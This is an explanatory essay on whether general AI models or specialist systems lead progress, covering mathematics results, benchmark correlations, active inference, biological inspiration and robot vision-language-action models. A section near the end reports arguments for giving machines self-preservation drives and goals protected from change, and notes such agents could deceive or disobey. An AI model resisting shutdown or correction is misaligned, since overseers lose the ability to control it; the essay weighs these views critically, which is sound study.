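General models then began to solve problems that no human had solved. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that in May 2026 one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from an internal version of Astra. The tokens used to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price of a cheaper OpenAI model. People prepared the manuscripts with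 the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the company began training another internal model on August 28. By September 5 the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts contained 372 families of results. Nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction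 that two others depended on.

The 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems and include partial progress as well as full solutions. No specialised system has produced anything comparable. The yield is remarkable for problems that experts had left open, especially since the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

It is less clear that a general model produced it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls the system an "internal frontier model" and does not disclose whether it had special training in mathematics. The company also says it needs to keep evaluating such models on other sciences and is working to release this one, which would be surprising if the model could only do mathematics. But a general model with a lot of extra mathematical practice would fit the same description. The Erdős result and Astra's ten results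 are therefore better evidence for general models, although there are fewer of them.

Even a general model may owe its mathematical skill to specialised practice. Developers of reasoning models typically use reinforcement learning on large numbers of mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. Such a model might prove theorems well because it has practised doing so, with little help from its knowledge of history or cooking. This would weaken the argument from transfer but not the whole single-path view, because the model would still have received a specialist's training and kept its other abilities.

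### Whether abilities rise together

If one model can absorb many skills, scores on unrelated tests should tend to rise together, and they do. The research group Epoch AI relies on this for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit the formula

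predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88%. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare two models that have no test in common. But giving each model only one number for ability assumes that ability lies on a single scale, so the index cannot by itself show that it does.

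Researchers can use factor analysis and related methods to estimate the number of scales instead of assuming it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, examined the scores of about 80 public language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and within each family of models, scores on that component rose steadily with the computing power used in training. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The number of factors depends on which tests and models researchers include, as it does in research on people.

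A common factor can also arise without a shared ability. Suppose three companies spend 1, 2 and 4 million dollars on AI, each splitting its budget equally between a chess program and a separate translation program. If each doubling of the budget adds 20 points to both programs' scores, the chess and translation scores will correlate perfectly. A factor analysis would find a single factor, reflecting budget, that explains all the variation in scores, even though the two programs share no weights and training one would not improve the other.

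Better evidence of transfer comes from changing the training data while keeping model size fixed. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on different mixtures of text and code. Including code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, compared with training on text alone. This is real transfer between tasks that look quite different, but it is fairly small.

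Correlated scores show that a developer can now improve many abilities at once by investing in one model, which is commercially important whatever causes the correlation. They don't show that the abilities share a mechanism, and they can't show that general models beat specialists, because specialists like AlphaFold aren't given these tests.

### Do large models converge on the same representation?

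In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues suggest that models trained on images and models trained on text will converge on the same statistical representation of the world as they improve, because images and sentences are records of the same world. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea that what we see are shadows of a more basic reality. If they are right, a model trained on several kinds of data would need only one representation for all of them, which would give a deeper explanation of transfer.

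Their main test used about 1,000 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each image, the test finds the ten other images with the closest numbers, then checks how many of their captions are among the ten closest to the original caption. The score is the fraction that match, and random lists would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision models, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

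Later tests have been mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's representations into another's without training on matched pairs of examples, which should be possible only if the two have similar structures. This is striking, but both models had learned from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity rise just because models get wider or deeper. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure. Different models still tended to give an item the same neighbours, but not the same distances from them. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement fell substantially when it was tested on far larger collections of images and captions. With 1,000 images, two models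 can match by both grouping the pictures of dogs together, but with millions they also have to match on which dogs are most alike.

The current evidence therefore supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which good models group things in roughly the same way. This similarity may help a language model learn to use images. But it gives little reason to think that a model of images and text already contains what it needs to predict protein structures, because that depends on the fine distinctions where models seem to differ.

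### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun has long argued that language models of the usual kind cannot become reliable at long tasks, however large they get. If he is right, the leading candidate for a single path fails for a reason that has nothing to do with specialists. A language model produces text one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake can lead it further and further astray. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat this argument and cite a 2024 lecture in which LeCun gave the formula

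P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

where e now stands for the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. If e is 0.01 and n is 100, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every token has the same chance of error, whatever came before, and that a single error ruins the whole answer. The second assumption fails when a model corrects itself. A model that writes a wrong line in a calculation can detect that the result is absurd and redo the line. If it makes an error at 1% of tokens and corrects 95% of those errors, uncorrected errors remain at only 0.05% of tokens. Its chance of success is then 0.9995^100, or about 95%, after 100 tokens, and about 61% after 1,000.

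OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that the original formula can be badly misleading. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. If every token had needed to be right, as the formula assumes, an even chance of success would have required an error rate below about one in 190 billion tokens. The agents surely made far more errors. But many of them were working at once, so a dead end in one line of work didn't have to spoil the others, and Lean could check the proof at the end.

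The assumption of a constant error rate also fails, sometimes in a way that supports LeCun's argument. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models long sequences of very simple steps. The models made more mistakes when the text they were given included their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

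METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, provides the most direct evidence on long tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. LeCun's formula is consistent with this only if the rate of uncorrected errors keeps falling steeply, and the argument gives no reason to think it won't.

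A version of the formula may still hold at a larger scale. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that METR's earlier results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. If that still holds, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on about 79% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 54-hour ones. Success would still decline exponentially with task length, as LeCun said, but far more slowly than his argument suggests, and more slowly with each new model.

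METR measured its longest time horizons on tasks with checkable answers, where a model can find its mistakes more easily by testing its work. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so checkable answers probably help but aren't necessary for improvement.

### Uneven abilities and remaining specialists

Freelance work is a harder test of generality than mathematics. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs and small games. A typical project had taken a professional more than ten hours. Each agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.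 Many of its failures were crude, such as files that would not open, videos far shorter than requested or childlike drawings.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 did acceptable work on 41.3% of the freelance projects in a test, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet an earlier version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science for about $2,000. A company therefore can't assume that a model capable of original mathematics can do its routine design work, though few human mathematicians could produce good animated videos either.

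This unevenness is evidence that AGI, on a demanding definition, has not arrived. It is much weaker evidence for the specialist approach, because no collection of specialists is known to do better on the same projects, and the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year came from general models.

Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are better evidence for specialists. Biologists who need a protein's structure still use AlphaFold or a related program, and a language model that helps them will normally run such a program instead of predicting the positions of the atoms itself.

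*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 40 years of reconstructed global weather. GenCast produces a set of possible forecasts, so it can estimate how likely a storm is. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. GenCast produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one chip, while the physics-based system takes hours on a supercomputer.

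GenCast fits both the bitter lesson and Goldfeder and colleagues' reply to it. It learned from data and produced more accurate forecasts than models built on decades of hand-written physics, although physics-based models had helped to produce its training data. But GenCast is still a specialist that can only forecast weather.

A language model would be poorly suited to the same job because of the form of the data. GenCast represents the globe as a grid of about a million points and tracks 84 quantities at each one, so a single state of the atmosphere is about 87 million numbers. Written out as text, it would be far longer than anything a language model normally processes. A general model that takes in data differently might avoid this problem.

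*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2025) describes Microsoft's Aurora, which suggests how far breadth can help within such a field. Its developers first trained it on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned copies to predict air pollution, ocean waves, the paths of tropical cyclones and high-resolution weather. The copies beat established forecasting systems on most of the measures tested. Each copy benefited from the original model's broad training, but that training covered only the atmosphere and oceans and included no text.

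## Why some researchers want AI modelled on living things

Aurora and GenCast learned about the weather from records that people had compiled, and no storm can harm either of them. Language models likewise learn mostly from text that people wrote and developers selected. Some researchers think that machines trained this way will never adapt as well as animals do, however much computing power developers add. They argue in five steps:

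1. Living things act to stay alive, so they have needs and goals from the start.
2. They learn largely from the consequences of their own actions.
3. In people, language comes later and gets its meaning from this earlier experience.
4. General models learn mostly from data that others chose, and developers attach images and actions to a framework of language.
5. General models therefore lack something that robust adaptation needs.

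The claim that animals learn by acting has some experimental support. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around. Both saw much the same things, but only the active kittens developed normally. The passive kittens mainly lacked the ability to guide their movements by sight, such as stretching out a paw towards an approaching surface. The experiment is therefore better evidence about skilled movement than about understanding.

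Acting also helps a learner to tell causes from correlations. A child may notice that a barometer's needle falls before rain, then push the needle down and find that this doesn't make it rain. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argue that testing a model against the world in this way is essential to genuine understanding. However, people have written down the results of many such tests, so a language model can learn about barometers from their accounts.

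Animals don't learn everything by acting. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe recordings from a roundworm with fewer than 400 neurons. Even while the worm was held still, its neural activity moved through distinct patterns for crawling forwards, reversing and turning, so much of its repertoire of movements is apparently innate. Paolo and colleagues suggest that language models could similarly supply the starting knowledge for an artificial agent that then learns by acting.

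The description of general models is also becoming less accurate, because developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge this trend but point out that designers still shape the rewards. They also think autonomy is hard to add later and has to influence training from the start. If they are right, adaptable agents will need their own line of development, separate from general models. If developers can instead add whatever is missing to general models, Pezzulo and Levin have identified ways to improve them rather than a second path.

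### A fixed goal and variable means

Pezzulo and Levin begin with a definition of intelligence usually credited to the psychologist William James, the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. A thirsty person can open a refrigerator, ask a waiter, drink from a river or, if stranded on an island without water, light a fire to attract a passing ship. The definition doesn't mention brains, so it can also apply to cells and machines.

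One of their examples is a tadpole that sees through an eye on its tail. In *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning* (2017), Blackiston, Vien and Levin removed tadpoles' eyes, grafted a developing eye near the tail, and used mild electric shocks to train the animals to avoid red light. In the tests, 76% of normal tadpoles learned to do so, compared with 5% of blind ones and 11% of those with a grafted eye. The difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. The researchers then used a migraine drug to make nerves grow out of the graft, and eight of the 24 tadpoles in which this worked learned to avoid the light. None of the nerves they traced reached the brain, so the signals may have travelled through the spinal cord.

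It is remarkable that any of them learned, since tadpoles did not evolve to use an eye in that position. But two thirds failed even with the drug, so the flexibility has limits.

Pezzulo and Levin add that living things also acquire new goals. They describe the range of those goals as a "cognitive light cone". *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) introduced the term as part of defining an individual by the scale of the goals it can pursue. In physics, a light cone marks the region of space and time that an event can affect. A bacterium's cognitive light cone covers the sugar concentration around it over the next few minutes. A person can work to stabilise world food prices over a century, longer than they will live.

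The cone can be large in one dimension and small in another. A honey bee, for example, pursues goals over a large area but not far into the future. Cones can also shrink. When a cell becomes cancerous, it stops helping to maintain an organ and returns to the much smaller goals of surviving and multiplying.

The cone is harder to apply to machines. A language model can draft a plan for the next hundred years, but the goal came from the person who asked. Pezzulo and Levin therefore propose measuring autonomy separately from flexibility and from the ability to take on new kinds of problem. They expect today's models to do well on flexibility within tasks people set, but less well on autonomy. This is still a research proposal, with no agreed units or tests.

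### Five principles from biology

Pezzulo and Levin attribute the flexibility of living things to five design principles. The most basic is autonomy. A bacterium swims in a straight line while conditions are good and turns at random more often when they get worse. Nobody sets it this task or supplies the data. The nearest machine counterparts are active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from, and self-play, as in AlphaZero. But AlphaZero's designers chose its game and its goal, and it doesn't have to do anything to keep itself running.

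Bodies also assemble themselves from parts that solve problems of their own. In a newt's kidney, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of each small tube. When researchers give the cells extra copies of their genes, the cells grow larger and fewer of them make a tube of the same size. If the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube. Some modular robots can assemble themselves, but people manufacture the modules and decide what each one does.

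Flatworms best illustrate the third principle, continuous rebuilding. In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) put 50 worms in separate dishes of barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium in and out of cells. Some died, but most lost their heads and grew new ones that could tolerate barium. Only 132 of about 39,700 genes differed in activity between 12 regrown worms and untreated worms.

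Pezzulo and Levin see this as the worms solving a problem they had never faced, by finding a few useful changes among tens of thousands of possible ones. But the worms were clones, and 10 of the 12 had similar patterns of gene activity, which would also fit an inherited response to any disturbance of the cells' salts. The researchers could not watch a worm search for a solution, because measuring its gene activity kills it.

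Continual learning, the machine counterpart of rebuilding, aims to add skills to a trained model without erasing old ones. Neural networks often lose earlier skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which suggests a real gap between AI and living things but doesn't show that only a biological design could close it.

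Living things also use physics to save effort. Gravity and the shape of an animal's legs do part of the work of walking, and engineers have built simple machines that walk this way with no active control. Other engineered examples are computer chips that imitate the brain's low energy use, and neural networks that are penalised during training for answers that violate physical laws.

The last principle is constant signalling, which lets the whole body guide its parts. If a surgeon grafts a salamander's tail onto its side, the tail slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become fingers. Nothing is wrong at the tip, so the signal to change must come from the rest of the body. Units in an artificial neural network also exchange signals, but designers usually fix the connections and the rules for updating them. Pezzulo and Levin note that "robot cancer" is not a problem today because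 the parts of machines have so little autonomy, but that this could change.

These cases show that biology has solved some hard problems, but engineers may not need the same solutions. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that the list is incomplete and mixes different levels of abstraction. Levin's laboratory also receives research funding from a company interested in AI inspired by biology.

### Active inference

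Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, expresses some of these ideas mathematically. According to the theory, an organism constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its prediction errors, either by correcting its model of the world or by changing the world. To raise a finger, for example, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised finger, and the muscles then move the finger, which makes the prediction true.

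To choose between plans, an active inference agent calculates the "expected free energy" of each and takes the plan with the lowest. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

G(π) = −I(s; o | π) − Σ q(o | π) ln p(o), summed over every possible observation o

Here π is a plan, s is the hidden state of the world and o is what the agent will observe. I(s; o | π) is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about s. q(o | π) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan. p(o) expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities, with the highest probabilities for the observations it wants most. A plan can therefore score well by being informative, by leading to preferred observations, or both.

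Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal can visit one of two bushes. It knows that the familiar bush has berries on 70% of days, at random. The new bush either always has berries or never does, and the animal thinks these are equally likely. One visit to the new bush would show which is true, so the information gain is ln 2, or 0.69. The animal would learn nothing from visiting the familiar bush. If its preferences are 0.9 for finding berries and 0.1 for finding none, the familiar bush has an expected log preference of 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or −0.76. In the table, a hungrier animal has preferences of 0.99 and 0.01.

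| Animal | Bush | Information gain | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly hungry | Familiar | 0 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mildly hungry | New | 0.69 | −1.20 | 0.51 |
| Very hungry | Familiar | 0 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| Very hungry | New | 0.69 | −2.31 | 1.61 |

The mildly hungry animal explores and the very hungry one goes where food is more likely. Without the information term, both would choose the familiar bush and might never discover whether the new one is always full. Curiosity also ends by itself, because after one visit the animal has nothing left to learn about the new bush. The new bush's G then becomes 0.11 if it had berries or 2.30 if it had none.

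Reinforcement learning can include curiosity too, usually as a bonus added to the reward. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) considers active inference more elegant because the information gain is already part of the formula. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that one objective can cover perception, control and learning, which engineers usually handle with separate parts. But someone still has to decide how much exploration is worth. In the example, changing the strength of the preferences reversed the choice, so with active inference they make that decision by setting the scale of p(o) instead of the size of a bonus.

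Nuijten and de Vries (2026) make the same point about the scale in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, but found that one setting worked across four simulated control problems. Their agent had to learn how each system behaved from scratch. In its tenth attempt at swinging up a pendulum, it kept the pendulum upright 75% of the time, and it managed 89% with a pole on a moving cart, beating several reinforcement learning methods on both. Without the information terms, it failed to reach the goal in its tenth attempt at three of the four problems, even though random actions could reach it. This is good evidence that curiosity helps when rewards are rare, but the problems are small and the researchers told the agent which observations to prefer. More generally, *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference agents often perform about as well as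 ordinary reinforcement learning on standard tests.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, proved that the information term can do harm. When an agent has tried an action N times, the information it expects from another try shrinks roughly as 1/N, but the error in its estimate of the action's value shrinks only as 1/√N. After 100 tries, the expected information has fallen to about a hundredth of its original size, and the error to about a tenth. An agent that gets poor early results from the best action can therefore stop trying it before it has enough evidence to correct its underestimate.

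Taking the square root of the information gain fixes this, but the repaired agent still has no better guarantee than a standard method if the goal never changes. The agent does better than that method when goals change in response to its own experience, because what it has learned is useful for any goal. Kandemir and Çelikok give the example of an agent that regulates itself like a body and adjusts its targets over time. So the mathematical case for this kind of curiosity is strongest for agents that resemble living things, although some other reinforcement learning methods share the advantage.

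### Grounding words in experience

Grounding is the link between a word and the thing or experience it is about. Pezzulo and colleagues use the example of asking a robot to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. The robot needs to know where the cup is, how to grip it, what would happen if it fell and why that would matter to people. Systems such as PaLM-E start from a language model, whereas a child handles objects first and learns the word "fragile" later. The researchers think learning in this order leaves no gap between words and the world, and support this with five examples from neuroscience, including navigation and the regulation of the body.

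When a rat explores a box, "place cells" in its hippocampus fire at particular locations. "Grid cells" in a neighbouring region fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern, and work like a system of coordinates. As the rat moves, bursts of activity trace possible routes ahead of it, which may help it plan. The same circuits also respond in tasks that have nothing to do with space. When rats had to hold down a lever as a tone changed pitch and release it at a target pitch, some of these cells fired at particular pitches. After people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were, brain scans showed a grid-like pattern as they compared the characters.

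This suggests that abstract thought reuses brain systems that evolved for navigation. It doesn't show that abstract thought requires experience of navigation. Grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has any such experience, which is some evidence against that requirement. A machine might get a similar map from its designers or from a different kind of training.

The brain also regulates the body. It infers states such as hunger, thirst and fatigue from many signals and tries to deal with them before they become dangerous, by means ranging from sweating to buying an umbrella. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this gives an animal its own standard of good and bad outcomes, whereas designers have to give a machine a reward. On this view, a robot with no needs would be missing part of the meaning of "careful". But it could still handle the cup properly if it predicted that dropping the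 cup would break it and upset the owner. It is much less clear whether the robot also needs something of its own at stake.

### Which features are essential

Pezzulo and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows with confidence which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. They also say it is unclear whether mostly passive training will ever reach a fundamental limit. This is a large concession, because the argument for copying living things depends on showing that at least one difference between animals and language models explains why the models fail, and that developers cannot remove it in some other way.

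Pezzulo and Levin recommend only that AI researchers look for principles in living things. The common objection that aircraft do not flap their wings counts more against copying details than against looking for principles. Engineers achieved flight by understanding lift, and aeroplanes now fly much faster than any bird, but early designers did learn from birds. The Wright brothers, for example, studied how birds twist their wings to keep their balance. Principles are harder to separate from details in the case of intelligence, because people could separate lift from flapping only once they understood flight, and nobody understands intelligence that well.

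Different kinds of training might also lead to similar results. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that active and passive learners could form similar representations of some things, such as space. There is also modest evidence that image and language models converge, which makes it risky to assume that different training must produce different results. Even if the results are the same, learning by acting might still be better in places that nobody has described, since a passive learner has no data about them.

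The most practical objection is that biology doesn't give engineers a method to follow. A team that wants to add vision to a language model knows roughly which data, hardware and training methods to use, but an instruction like "build the machine from parts with their own goals" does not specify an algorithm. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that neuroscience is not yet precise enough to guide engineering in detail, and that the methods behind today's models may not carry over to a more biological approach. They suspect that language models have advanced faster partly because text suits existing hardware. That could explain why the biological approach is behind, but it isn't evidence that the approach would overtake language models on different hardware.

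### Machines with needs of their own

If robust adaptation requires needs and goals that come from the machine itself, it may also require a machine that wants to keep existing. Paolo and colleagues welcome this. They want agents to prioritise their own continued existence and their ties with people, because an agent whose survival depends on its beliefs has a reason to care whether they are true. They expect such agents to be easier to align with human values, since people already know how to guide children and pets, but they still think the agents would need oversight.

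Paolo and colleagues consider the systems that recommend posts on social media closer to embodiment than language models are, because these systems learn from constant interaction with people and survive only if they hold people's attention. Yet they acknowledge that the same systems can encourage addiction, which shows that a machine can depend on people without being good for them.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, agrees that general intelligence needs drives, including curiosity and self-preservation. Even a robot waiter would be useless if it needed instructions whenever something unexpected happened, but the independence and imagination that let it cope would also let it deceive and disobey. Minai therefore thinks that complete alignment is impossible for such agents, and that the most people can expect is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as with well-behaved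 people and trained animals.

Minai still prefers agents that resemble animals. People can guess why a bee stings or a bird flies away because they share similar drives, while a machine with an alien mind would be much harder to understand. Minai also wants developers to teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do, and compares the current practice of correcting a finished model to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves.

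Other researchers would rather not give machines such drives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that self-preservation can arise even if nobody builds it in, because a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. He proposes making machines uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

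Minai's case for self-preservation seems to conflate avoiding damage with resisting shutdown. A robot waiter has to avoid falling down the stairs, but it can do that by treating damage as something bad, without objecting when the restaurant's owner turns it off. Animals cannot separate the two, because an animal that stops functioning usually dies, but a machine can stop and start again unharmed. Designers could therefore try to copy an animal's care for its body without its resistance to being stopped, although Russell's coffee example shows that this resistance might return as a side effect of other goals.

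Active inference would not solve this problem by itself. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* criticises standard reinforcement learning because the agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward is correct. But Kandemir and Çelikok explain that the usual form of active inference does not revise its preferences in light of evidence either. Pezzulo and Levin point out that organisms similarly protect their most basic goals from change, and suggest that machines might benefit from doing the same. This would help a machine keep pursuing its goals in unfamiliar conditions, but it would be dangerous if the designers had chosen the wrong goals.

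Such a mistake would be harder to find in a machine that kept rebuilding itself. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that it is unclear how to reliably evaluate or control a machine that keeps changing both its program and its hardware. Tests done before its release would be weak evidence of how it would behave a year later.

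## Robots, world models and learning in unfamiliar settings

Few companies now building adaptable robots take the biological approach. Most start with a general model trained on text and pictures, then train it to move a machine. If that is enough, adaptable agents may be just an extension of general models. Other researchers build agents around world models that contain no language, and their results are good enough to leave the question open.

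### From camera images to motor commands

The usual design is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a small one that runs on the robot itself. It takes in an instruction, camera images and numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs numbers for the robot's movements. The steps in between are roughly these:

1. The model cuts each camera image into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink".
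2. A pretrained vision-language model, which has already learned to answer questions about pictures, processes the patches and words together and relates the instruction to the right parts of the image.
3. The model outputs the next movement, or a short series of movements.
4. Conventional control software drives the motors. The cameras then take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

The second step is the reason to start from a general model. A robot may never have handled a colander, but the web has many pictures of colanders.

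*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a model that outputs movements as if they were text. Each movement has a change in the hand's position, a change in its angle and a setting for the gripper, with every number rounded to one of 256 levels. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way along an axis, each level covers about 0.4 millimetres. Because the movements are ordinary tokens, Google could train one network on both robot demonstrations and web data.

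Google ran about 6,000 trials. In those with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1, which was not built on a vision-language model. But RT-2 was also vastly larger, as Lee points out, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the web data contributed.

Producing movements one token at a time is slow, and the largest version of RT-2 managed only one to three movements a second. The robotics company Physical Intelligence sped this up in its model π0 (October 2024) by attaching a smaller network, the "action expert", to a vision-language model with 3 billion weights. The action expert refines random numbers into 50 consecutive movements, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. At 50 movements a second, each pass produces one second of motion.

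Google DeepMind's larger robots divide the work between two models. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a reasoning model talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action (VLA) model moves the body. The reasoning model is so close to a general one that Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to Gemini 3.5 Flash's documentation for its known limitations.

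A general model can even control a robot without a VLA. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes Google's general model Argon using a robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside. In another demonstration, Argon had to get a four-legged robot to open a pedal bin, so it first built a simulation of the bin and practised stepping on the pedal there. However, Argon controlled the arm by calling ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place", between two and 20 times per task. Other software handled everything that had to happen quickly.

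### Tests on factory lines and in unfamiliar homes

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it had tested on more than 200 tasks. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives success rates for several of these tasks.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
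| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These improvements are among the largest. Across whole categories of task, the success rate rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, so success on a typical task must have improved much less than on the toolbox task.

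The same model controlled a humanoid robot on a Mercedes production line, where it picked parts out of bins and placed them in the right trays with a 96% success rate. This is impressive for a robot with hands, but a robot that handled one part a minute would still make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. The model also needed several weeks of extra training for this job, so the result is better evidence of skill than of adaptability.

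Homes a robot has never been in are a better test. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence sent robots running π0.5 into new homes to clean kitchens and bedrooms. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing housework, and 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as different robots and the web. Success in unfamiliar homes rose with the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 training homes, the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes.

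The company Figure has since published results from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials, counting only those in which they finished the whole task. A version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores, and according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, it plans to spend a billion dollars on such recordings within a year. These results are among the clearest evidence that physical data is valuable, but the data came from people, so robots may not have to collect most of it themselves.

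More robot data helps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a model that learned from over 100,000 hours of real robot movements. On a large test in simulated kitchens, it succeeded at 57.4% of the tasks, 10.8 percentage points more than the previous best model. Its biggest gain was on combinations of tasks that were missing from its training. A person has been awake for about 100,000 hours by the age of 17, and would do far better at these tasks despite having spent very little of that time in kitchens.

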